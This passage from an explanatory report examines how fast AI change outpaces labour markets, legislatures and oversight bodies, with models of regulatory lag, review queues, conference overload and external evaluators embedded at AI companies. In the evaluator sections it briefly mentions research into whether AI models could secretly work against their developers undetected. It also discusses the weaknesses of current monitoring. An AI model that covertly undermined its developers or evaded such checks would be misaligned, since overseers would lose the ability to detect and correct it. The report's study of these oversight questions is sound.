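So far the decline, about 2% a year, has been slow enough for employers to manage without many dismissals, because call centre staff change jobs often. If 30 out of every 100 leave each year, an employer can shrink its staff at that rate by replacing 28 of them. Much of the harm then falls on people looking for work, who have fewer openings to apply for.

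AI may already be affecting young American workers. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while older workers in the same occupations had been largely unaffected. The figure doesn't show whether the young people found other work. When young women stopped becoming telephone operators in the 1920s and 1930s, most of those who would have taken the job seem to have found another.

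### Moving or making way for the young

In the best-documented cases, economies adjusted more through a new generation choosing different work than through established workers moving into equally good jobs. Some telephone operators and factory workers changed jobs, but they often ended up worse off. Newcomers accounted for most of the recovery in the towns hit by Chinese imports, and young women who might have become operators started out in other occupations.

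The speed of a decline therefore matters regardless of how much novelty people can absorb. Suppose an occupation's workers are spread evenly over 40-year careers and employers stop hiring. If the jobs disappear over 40 years, everyone can reach retirement. If they disappear over 20 years, half the workers have to find other work or stop working, and over ten years three-quarters do. Some workers also leave by choice, so an occupation with high turnover can shrink much faster without dismissals. Economists who model the best speed of automation try to weigh the harm to displaced workers against the benefits of having the technology sooner.

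Young people entering the workforce also need other jobs to take. Offices and restaurants were hiring when the telephone exchanges closed, and Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women fared worse in cities dominated by manufacturing and in cities where the Great Depression had weakened demand. Former call centre workers are moving into sales and office jobs, which AI may also come to do. If AI improves at many kinds of work at once, young people could lose the alternatives that protected earlier generations, even if each occupation shrinks no faster than telephone operation did.

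## How far law and regulation fall behind

Workers who lose their jobs to AI may need income support or retraining, and the public needs rules against dangerous uses. Both usually require new laws, which can take years. In 1922, the American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the idea of "cultural lag", the delay between a change in technology and the matching change in laws, norms and institutions. He tried to measure it in one case, industrial accidents.

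### Half a century of industrial accidents

When people worked with hand tools, accidents were fairly rare, and negligence law dealt with them tolerably well. An injured worker could sue a careless employer. Machines then made accidents common, while courts began making these suits harder to win, in England in 1837 and in the United States in 1841. An employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, had been partly careless himself, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake.

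Ogburn used later accident rates to estimate deaths and injuries among the roughly 3.5 million American men who worked in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade in 1870. If one in a thousand died at work each year, there were 3,500 deaths, along with about 100,000 injuries that disabled someone for at least four weeks. He concluded that the country had needed a better system by some time between 1850 and 1870.

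The better system was workers' compensation, which pays an injured worker a set amount without a lawsuit over who was at fault. Five states had such laws in force at the start of 1912, and 42 of the 48 did ten years later. Ogburn dated the change to about 1915, so the lag was 45 to 65 years.

Germany passed a workers' compensation law in the 1880s, so the speed of industrialisation can't fully explain the American delay. Courts struck down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York, and employers who rarely lost lawsuits had little reason to want a new system. Once states began to weaken employers' old legal defences, lawsuits became more expensive, and many employers came to support compensation.

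The end of a lag is usually easier to date than its beginning. Someone who thought the old law became unacceptable only in 1890 would calculate a lag of 25 years from the same facts. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* describes how many intellectuals kept using the idea of cultural lag after critics had shown how subjective it was. In a 1924 review, *Social Change*, the psychologist Floyd Allport praised Ogburn's account of cultural lag but objected that Ogburn treated culture as separate from human action. Saying that the law lagged behind can indeed hide the fact that some people wanted the delay.

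### Too early to know, too late to change

Ogburn's example suggests governments should act sooner. The British writer David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why this is hard. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In the early 1900s, for example, a British royal commission on motor cars worried about the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads. Before people understood what cars did to the air and to cities, they had built suburbs where residents needed cars.

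Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI. Waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed, but acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. Rules can also outlast their purpose. A British law of 1865 required someone to walk in front of every self-propelled road vehicle, and Parliament didn't exempt light vehicles until 1896.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, sets out two conditions for correcting a decision about AI. Evidence of a problem has to reach someone with the authority to act on it, and a workable alternative has to exist. A public service can keep the legal right to leave its cloud provider long after leaving has become impractical, because it may have to rewrite its software, move large amounts of data and retrain its staff.

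### A formula for the lag

Suppose that y is the level of regulation that current technology calls for, measured on some scale, and x is the level in force. An institution that always closes the gap at the same proportional rate follows the equation

dx/dt = (y − x) / τ

Here τ is the institution's response time in years. If τ is 3, the institution closes the gap at a rate of one-third a year. If the technology moves y forward at a constant speed g, the gap d = y − x changes at the rate

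dd/dt = g − d/τ

The gap stops changing when the two terms on the right are equal, which happens at

d = gτ

If the technology moves two steps a year and τ is three years, the rules end up six steps behind. If the technology speeds up to four steps a year, the gap settles at 12 steps. The rules are three years out of date in both cases, but the faster technology moves twice as far in that time.

The equation assumes that an institution works faster whenever it has more to do, but a legislature has limited days in session and can debate only so many bills. Suppose its top speed is 1.5 steps a year. If the technology moves at one step a year, the gap settles at three steps as before. If it moves at two, the gap eventually grows by half a step every year without limit, much as the delay grew for the regulator that took a year over each six-month generation of models. The top speed is a critical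 rate, the fastest change the institution can follow.

Climate scientists and mathematicians have studied a different kind of critical rate. In a 2012 paper on tipping points, Peter Ashwin and colleagues described "rate-induced tipping", in which a system can keep up with a slow change but not with the same change if it comes faster. In peat soil, for example, microbes give off heat, which escapes if the air warms slowly. If the air warms fast enough, the heat builds up and the peat can catch fire.

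In a simple version, a system can recover only while it is within some distance R of its target. Since the lag approaches gτ, the system eventually loses track if the change continues at a speed of

g > R/τ

If τ is three years and R is nine steps, the critical speed is three steps a year. A change of 30 steps is harmless if it takes 15 years, because the gap never exceeds six steps. If it takes six years, the gap passes nine steps before the end of the third year.

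This is probably the closest mathematical counterpart to Toffler's claim, since the amount of change is the same and only the speed differs. A regulator might behave this way if its experts left for industry once its rules became irrelevant, or if AI companies grew so important that governments no longer dared to restrain them. The law could then stay behind even if AI stopped improving, whereas a legislature that was merely working at its top speed would catch up. Nobody has measured τ, R or a top speed for any legislature, so these formulas can't predict when AI law will fail.

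### Six doublings late

Suppose that a rule takes 36 months from first draft to enforcement, while some measure of AI capability doubles every six months. The rule arrives six doublings late:

2^(36/6) = 2^6 = 64

If AI systems' scores double every six months, a rule that takes effect three years after it was designed would apply to systems that score 64 times as high as those the legislators based it on. This factor depends heavily on the doubling time. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) cites METR's earlier estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, which would give a factor of about 35. At the more recent pace of four months, the factor would be 512.

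None of these figures measures harm, which also depends on how many people use the systems, what they use them for and how good the defences are. If AI can complete a 64-hour task instead of a one-hour task, criminals won't necessarily find 64 times as many victims. If harm grew in line with the number of users, and that number doubled every 18 months, harm would quadruple in three years. But it could grow much more than 64-fold if models went from giving no help to someone making a biological weapon to giving a great deal.

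Some rules also work almost as well when they lag behind the technology. A duty to report serious accidents makes sense for weak and strong models alike, and laws against fraud applied to AI from the start. Fixed technical thresholds become outdated much faster. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with less computing power, and these will fall below a fixed threshold. The Act lets the European Commission change this threshold without a new law.

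### What made some responses faster

| Response | Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation in the United States | Accidents became common in 1850–70 | Most industrial states had laws by about 1915 | 45–65 years |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Scientists' warning in June 1974 | Treaty signed in September 1987 | 13 years |
| American law on drug testing | Senate hearings began in December 1959 | Law passed in October 1962 | Nearly 3 years |
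| Delay to the EU AI Act | Proposal in November 2025 | In force in July 2026 | 8 months |

The 1962 US drug law moved quickly only at the end. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry for over two years, and his bill was struggling in Congress. In July 1962 the American public learned about thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress passed the law within three months. It could act that fast because it already had a bill, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was already there to enforce it. The law made companies prove that their drugs worked, but the FDA's review of older drugs lasted into the 1980s.

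A crisis also sped up action on the ozone layer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. Governments had signed a general convention on the ozone layer two months earlier, so diplomats already had a forum for negotiations. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the British report, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were to blame.

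The Montreal Protocol's first limits were too weak, but the treaty was easy to strengthen. Its members can tighten the limits on substances it already covers without asking every national parliament to ratify the change. In 1990 they agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

CFCs were easier to regulate than AI because a small number of companies made them and could develop substitutes. Both cases show that a crisis helps most when officials have prepared for it. Relying on a crisis is a poor plan for AI, since the first one could be a catastrophe.

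### Europe's timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its main duties were set to take effect later, in stages.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or form part of a medical device. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the EU postponed these duties shortly before the first were due to apply.

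| Part of the AI Act | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | No change |
| Watermarks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
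| Ban on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |

The European Union's rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules, attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to check compliance. Companies could not easily follow the rules while their details were unfinished.

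The Commission wanted the new deadlines to depend on whether the standards were ready, but the final law set fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fixed dates are easier to plan for, though the standards could be late again. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time, and that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding.

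The EU can act fast when it faces a deadline. It passed the postponement in eight months by splitting it off from a larger package of digital laws, most of which is still being negotiated.

### The United States and China

American states have moved faster than Congress. California's governor vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced AI in September 2024, then a year later signed a narrower one that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. Colorado adopted a broad law against discrimination by AI in May 2024, but the next year it delayed the law's start from February to June 2026.

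Congress has passed narrow AI laws but no comprehensive one. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A single national law would spare companies from following dozens of different state laws. But a weak one would override the only American rules that have kept up at all.

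The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Later that month Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI, and suggested a special committee to help it keep pace. According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (Giella, 2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen wants enforceable rules now and a longer-term framework that can adapt. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, and the president can veto its bills.

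China has relied on its existing regulators. Its internet regulator and six other agencies put interim rules for generative AI into force in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. A general AI law has taken longer. The government listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, according to the news outlet ifeng.

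Deepfakes are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Sexual deepfakes of real people began to spread widely in late 2017, so the dates of later rules give a rough comparison of how quickly China, the United States and the EU responded. China issued rules on deepfakes in 2022. In 2025 the United States made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a complaint. The EU's ban on AI systems that make them comes more than a year after the US law. But Nagar and Eaves note that China often applied its rules poorly, so the first country to pass a rule did not necessarily protect people best. They also write that American platforms at first removed deepfakes in response to complaints about copyright but not privacy, because existing law gave them a reason to act only on copyright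 complaints.

### Can a slow legislature be safe?

A legislature can set the aims of a law once and give a faster agency the power to update the details as new models appear. In the earlier example, where technology moves two steps a year, rules from a legislature with a response time of three years end up six steps behind. Rules from an agency with a response time of six months would be one step behind. The FDA can approve each drug without a new law, and the Montreal Protocol became stricter in much the same way.

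Delegation works only if the body given the task acts faster than the legislature. The AI Act left technical details to European standards organisations, and their delays helped push back its timetable. An agency also needs enough expert staff and clear legal powers. American agencies have had less room to extend old laws to new technology since June 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges must decide what an unclear law means instead of deferring to the agency. Congress would therefore have to define an AI regulator's powers more carefully, which could take time.

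Moving quickly can also reduce public control. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, criticise the Senate for doing much of its work on AI in private in 2023. Three years later there was still no comprehensive law, so the secrecy does not seem to have sped up legislation much.

Haste can produce bad rules, because legislators who act within weeks of a scandal may not hear from the people who will have to follow the law. But taking longer doesn't guarantee a good rule. The EU worked on the AI Act for more than three years, and the Act required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. In 2026 the EU softened this to a duty to support such learning, because the original rule didn't suit every company and burdened small ones.

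Legislators can limit the damage from a hasty rule by giving it an expiry date or a compulsory review. The AI Act already requires regular reviews of its list of banned practices, which makes it easier to add to the list as new abuses appear. Companies may put off complying with a temporary rule if they expect it to lapse, so expiry dates work better for rules that are cheap to follow.

The case for waiting also depends on whether the harm can be undone. If labels on AI-generated images turn out to be confusing, a legislature can change them the following year, but no later law can recall all the copies of a dangerous model that a company has published for anyone to download.

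## Oversight capacity and its limits

Oversight capacity is how much the responsible people and institutions can test, review and correct AI in a given time. It can run short even when the rules are up to date. For example, a law that makes AI companies test their models achieves little if nobody has time to examine the results.

Oversight can be delayed at every stage. Outside evaluators need the company to give them access to a new model and the relevant records, and negotiating confidentiality terms may take weeks. The examination takes longer if there is no established test for the danger. An executive or official then has to decide whether to release the model, often with a launch date approaching. If the decision is wrong, someone has to notice and have the power to reverse it.

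### Why a nearly full queue is slow

When cases have to wait their turn, a small increase in load can cause a long delay. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of reviews a team can complete in a month, and λ is the number of cases that arrive in a month.

Suppose a team can complete 20 reviews a month. If 16 cases arrive each month, the team is busy 80% of the time and an average case takes about a week, including the wait. If 19 arrive, the team is busy 95% of the time and an average case takes a month, so increasing the load by less than a fifth quadruples the time. If 20 or more arrive, the backlog keeps growing.

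The delay grows so sharply because cases arrive irregularly. A team with spare time can clear the backlog from a busy week in the next quiet one, while a team with almost none may need months. For the same reason, extra staff can greatly shorten the delay when a team is close to its limit. If the team with 19 cases a month could complete 24 reviews instead of 20, the average time would fall from a month to about six days.

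The formula assumes that cases arrive independently. AI companies often release models close together, as four of them did in late 2025, so the real delays could be longer. The formula also assumes that reviewers take as long as they need. If they have a fixed deadline, a heavier load leaves less time for each case and leads to more mistakes instead of longer delays.

### A conference with twice as many papers

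The call for papers for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, set a submission deadline of 2 November 2026 and promised decisions by 1 February 2027. The previous two conferences had each received about 800 papers. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee wrote that it could reasonably expect 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new limits. In November, STOC's public list showed 1,665 papers.

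The committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. It also expects more mediocre papers. Researchers in the field usually know STOC's standards and hold back work that falls short, but newcomers may not, so reviewers can rely less on authors to screen their own work.

The committee has 99 members. If each paper needs three reviews, that comes to about 50 reviews per member, compared with 24 for a committee of the same size handling 800 papers. Outside reviewers do some of this work, but many of them are also writing papers.

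For 2027, the STOC committee limited each author to five papers and ended anonymous submission, partly to make authors stand behind their work. Each paper also needed a 20-to-30-minute video of an author explaining it. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, papers without a video by 16 November would count as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which would total nearly 700 hours, but they may reject a paper solely for a poor talk.

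The video requirement puts more of the burden on authors to show that they understand their results. Someone who has copied a proof from a chatbot will probably struggle to explain it for 20 minutes, although AI could help them rehearse. The limit of five papers seems to have been too loose to stop the growth, since submissions still doubled, though there might have been even more without it. The limit restrains only the most prolific authors, not people who used to submit one paper and now submit three. The committee calls all these rules experiments.

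Other conferences have the same problem. The STOC committee reports that submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, rose by 50% and 66%. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, they rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. The computer-vision conference CVPR already capped submissions at 25 papers per author. To tie submissions to the supply of reviewers, it added a rule for 2027 that each author can submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced an extra layer of senior chairs for their conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

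### Security reports and grant applications

Reports of security flaws can overwhelm small teams in the same way. Volunteers and a few paid developers maintain curl, a free program that transfers data on billions of devices. They paid people who found security flaws in it. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about 20% of that year's reports were AI-generated "slop" and only about 5% described a real vulnerability. Three or four of the security team's seven members would review each report, each spending between half an hour and three hours on it. If three people spend an hour each on a report and one report in 20 is genuine, the team spends 60 person-hours for every real flaw.

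Stenberg ended the rewards in January 2026. But AI had also helped curl in autumn 2025, when a researcher sent the team a long list of possible faults that AI tools had found, which led to about 50 fixes. Much of the trouble came from people who sent in AI's findings without checking them.

In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health also decided to accept no more than six grant applications a year from each lead researcher. It had found that one researcher submitted more than 40 in a single round, and it suspected that some people were using AI to write large numbers of applications.

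These institutions had relied on the effort of writing a paper, report or application to limit how many they received. They never had to plan for authors who could produce ten in the time it used to take to write one. A government agency that takes public comments or complaints could face the same problem.

### Who tests the most capable AI

Few people outside the AI companies test the companies' most capable models. The table gives the size and powers of the main public bodies that do.

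| Public body | Resources | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | Companies give it voluntarily |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, when it had a different name | Voluntary agreements with companies |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom work on model safety | Legal power to demand information and evaluate models since August 2026 |

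The British institute has the strongest technical team of the three, but it can't force a company to hand over a model. The EU AI Office can, though it also has to supervise compliance with the rest of the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

Outside testers have often had little time to examine models before release. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some of its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often tested only the final version, shortly before release. By then the company's own staff may have been using the model for months, and a serious finding could mean cancelling a launch.

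Testers also have to replace tests that have become too easy for models. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability, so those tests could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

Surveys are a poor substitute for direct measurement. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower.

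Faster progress can therefore strain evaluators in two ways, because more models arrive and each one needs harder tests. In the earlier example, suppose that 16 cases still arrive each month but harder tests cut the team's capacity from 20 reviews to 17. The average time then rises from a week to a month. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that reliable testing before release had already become harder.

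### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for an outside organisation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a limited trial of this approach, in which METR spent a month assessing how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally.

METR's later study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic went much further. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or about half a year's work for one person. They interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

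This was enough for METR to reach a conclusion that no outsider could have reached from public data alone. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the team lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and improving its models. It redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which METR had seen but could not publish.

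METR also reviewed Anthropic's August report on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it assessed. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 in the meantime, and a warning that arrives so late can only improve later decisions.

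Anthropic has since widened access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had started to give a METR team access similar to that of employees. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six people have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information and makes the final decision on what falls into those categories. Most of METR's eleven weeks came before this announcement, so its November reports provide little evidence of how well the new arrangement works.

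OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that they are getting less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The first phase of METR's work there, for example, covers a single large training run. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

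Anthropic compares its evaluators with examiners who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. Bank examiners, by contrast, work for public regulators that can order a bank to change what it does.

Gyges is right about authority, but METR has shown some independence by publishing conclusions that Anthropic would not have liked. Its position is still awkward. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic.

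A well-founded warning has no effect if a company can change the rules once a model reaches a threshold. Mowshowitz accepts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that companies sometimes have good reasons to relax a rule, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons when a decision is pending. A government could reduce this problem by giving a regulator the final decision, but the regulator would then need enough staff to avoid becoming the slowest step in the process.

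### More reviewers, fewer releases and liability

More staff would help most where evaluators already know what to do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that they know this for the risk of losing control of AI. Auditors usually check specific claims against agreed standards, but researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Hiring 50 more auditors would not supply those methods, though some of them could work on better ones. New staff also take up experienced colleagues' time while they learn, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

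Evaluators with standing access to a company can learn its systems once instead of starting over with every model, and can spot problems during training, when they are easier to fix. But standing access also creates another way for secrets to leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It found no sign that they had reached sensitive information, but it increased its spending on security. An evaluator working inside several rival companies would be an even more attractive target.

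In the earlier example, if fewer releases cut the number of cases from 19 a month to 16, the average time would fall from a month to a week, just as it can with extra staff. But if companies released half as many models and each had changed twice as much, evaluators might save little work. Apollo Research also argues that some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, so a limit on public releases would not address them.

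Liability gives companies a reason to do more of the checking themselves. A developer that has to pay for the harm its models cause benefits from finding faults early, and so does its insurer. In the nineteenth century, American insurers that covered steam boilers also inspected them. But court cases are slow, victims may struggle to prove that a particular model harmed them, and a disaster could cost more than a company owns. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI, then withdrew it in 2025.

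Of these remedies, standing access with enough independent staff looks the most useful for frontier models, because it addresses both late access and slow examination. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five proposed elements of AI legislation. Anthropic, which Amodei heads, plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if companies give their findings little weight when making decisions.

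### Can AI review as much as it produces?

If AI lets people write more papers and build more models, it may also let reviewers check more. The best evidence for this comes from a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, in which Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) used AI to sort breast scans by risk. Two radiologists normally read each scan, but in the AI group most scans needed only one. This reduced the number of readings by 44%, and the screening found at least as many cancers. The same radiologists could therefore have screened about 1.8 times as many women.

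Breast screening is an unusually favourable case for overseeing AI. The task stays much the same from year to year, and doctors eventually learn which women had cancer, so researchers can measure what the AI missed. Mathematics has a similar advantage when authors supply proofs that a computer can check. A reviewer then doesn't have to check the proof for errors, but still has to judge whether the theorem matches the authors' claim and whether the result is important. Evaluators of frontier AI rarely have a definite answer to check against.

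Some reviewers already use AI. The STOC committee made submissions public partly so that reviewers could put them into AI tools without breaking confidentiality, but it expects reviewers to use these tools to support their own judgement. For its 2026 conference, STOC also offered authors feedback from an AI tool before they submitted. This can remove errors before they reach a reviewer, but it doesn't reduce the number of papers and might encourage people to submit more.

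In an experiment at ICLR 2025, an AI tool suggested improvements to more than 20,000 reviews. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, which became longer and more informative. This improvement in quality doesn't show that the reviewers could handle more papers.

AI can't produce more human attention. Suppose a conference has a fixed number of reviewers, who can spend nine hours on each paper. If submissions triple, as they did at ICLR in a year, reviewers have three hours per paper. If submissions triple again, they have one. To keep reviews as thorough as before, AI would have to do two-thirds of the work after the first increase and eight-ninths after the second. The same calculation applies to a fixed team evaluating a growing number of AI models.

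Authors can save time by letting AI do work they don't fully understand, but reviewers who do the same no longer provide an independent check. AI may therefore speed up production more than review, even if it is equally good at both. The gap should be smallest where software can verify the result and largest where someone has to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

As reviewers get less time for each case, they may start to approve what they don't understand. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced were correct only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment was small and used deliberately wrong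 suggestions, but it shows that an expert's approval of AI's work does not guarantee an independent judgement.

Institutions can check for this with cases whose answers they already know. Some airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether staff notice them. A conference could send its reviewers papers that contain a planted error, and an AI company could put a known fault in the records that its evaluators and their AI tools examine. If people catch a smaller share of these faults as they review more cases, the number of cases reviewed overstates the gain in oversight capacity.

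## Slowing or staging AI: models, proposals and objections

If reviewers and legislators can't speed up enough, governments or companies could slow AI down instead. Pacing means setting how fast companies develop AI, release it or put it to use. Each stage can be limited separately. For example, a government could tax machines that replace workers while research on better machines continues at full speed. Economists have mostly studied limits on use, while the main proposals of 2026 concern development.

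### Giving displaced workers more time

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, asked whether governments should slow the use of a technology that makes everyone better off in the long run. In their model, the technology does certain jobs more cheaply each year. Wages in those jobs fall, wages elsewhere rise, and workers leave the affected jobs at a fixed rate. They set this rate at 2.7% a year to match what happened to Americans in routine jobs after 1985. At that rate, retirement aside, 76% of the workers would still be in the affected jobs after ten years. If 20% a year could move, 14% would remain.

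A temporary tax on a technology slows the fall in wages in the affected jobs while workers move to other work. Lehr and Restrepo found that the best tax on automating routine jobs would have been 7.5 to 10% in the first decade, and would then have gradually declined. They also studied Colombia, which cut its tariffs steeply within two years from 1990. In their model, Colombia would have done better to keep a quarter of the original protection for ten years.

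Lehr and Restrepo's work supports slowing the use of AI for workers' sake, but not slowing its development. A tax that slows use raises money the government can give back to households, and the better technology still exists. If the technology improves more slowly, workers get the same extra time to adjust, but the economy produces less and the government collects nothing. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that if automation technology had advanced 50% more slowly, welfare would have been 0.42% lower, even without a tax.

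Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at limits on workers' borrowing. Suppose a clerk's income drops from $40,000 to $25,000 for three years while she retrains, then recovers. She would like to borrow against her later income, but no bank will lend her enough. Her employer weighs the costs and benefits of automation using the ordinary interest rate, which doesn't reflect how badly she needs money in those three years. Employers therefore automate too fast, even for a government that doesn't care about equality.

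Without a tax, half of the automation in the model happens within 16 years. The best policy is a tax that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and disappears by year 25. It extends the time to reach the halfway point to 22 years. If automation proceeds at a constant proportional rate, the tax reduces the share completed after ten years from about 35% to 27%. The displaced workers' welfare rises by 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations 0.08%. To help displaced workers as much with cash, the government would have to give them about $20,000 each on average.

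The overall gain is only 0.20%, compared with 4% in Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 draft. Because these estimates differ so much, the case for some slowing looks firmer than any estimate of how much it would help.

Automation may also reduce demand for what other firms sell, because displaced workers spend less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this problem. If ten equal firms share a market, each bears a tenth of the sales lost through its own automation, and its rivals bear the rest. A tax could make each firm pay for the other nine-tenths. The government could give the money to displaced workers, although generous payments might reduce their incentive to retrain.

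A tax on automation would be harder to apply to AI than to industrial robots. The same AI subscription may replace one employee and help another, so a tax on all AI would also discourage uses that make workers more productive. The estimates come from changes that took decades, and the best tax on a much faster change could be quite different.

### Waiting to learn about the risks

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give another reason to adopt a technology gradually. They assume that it might turn out to be disastrous and that some sectors could not stop using it if it did. For example, schools might be unable to withdraw AI tutors after discovering that they harm learning. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. A sector should switch when its extra output this year exceeds the loss it risks this year:

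Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

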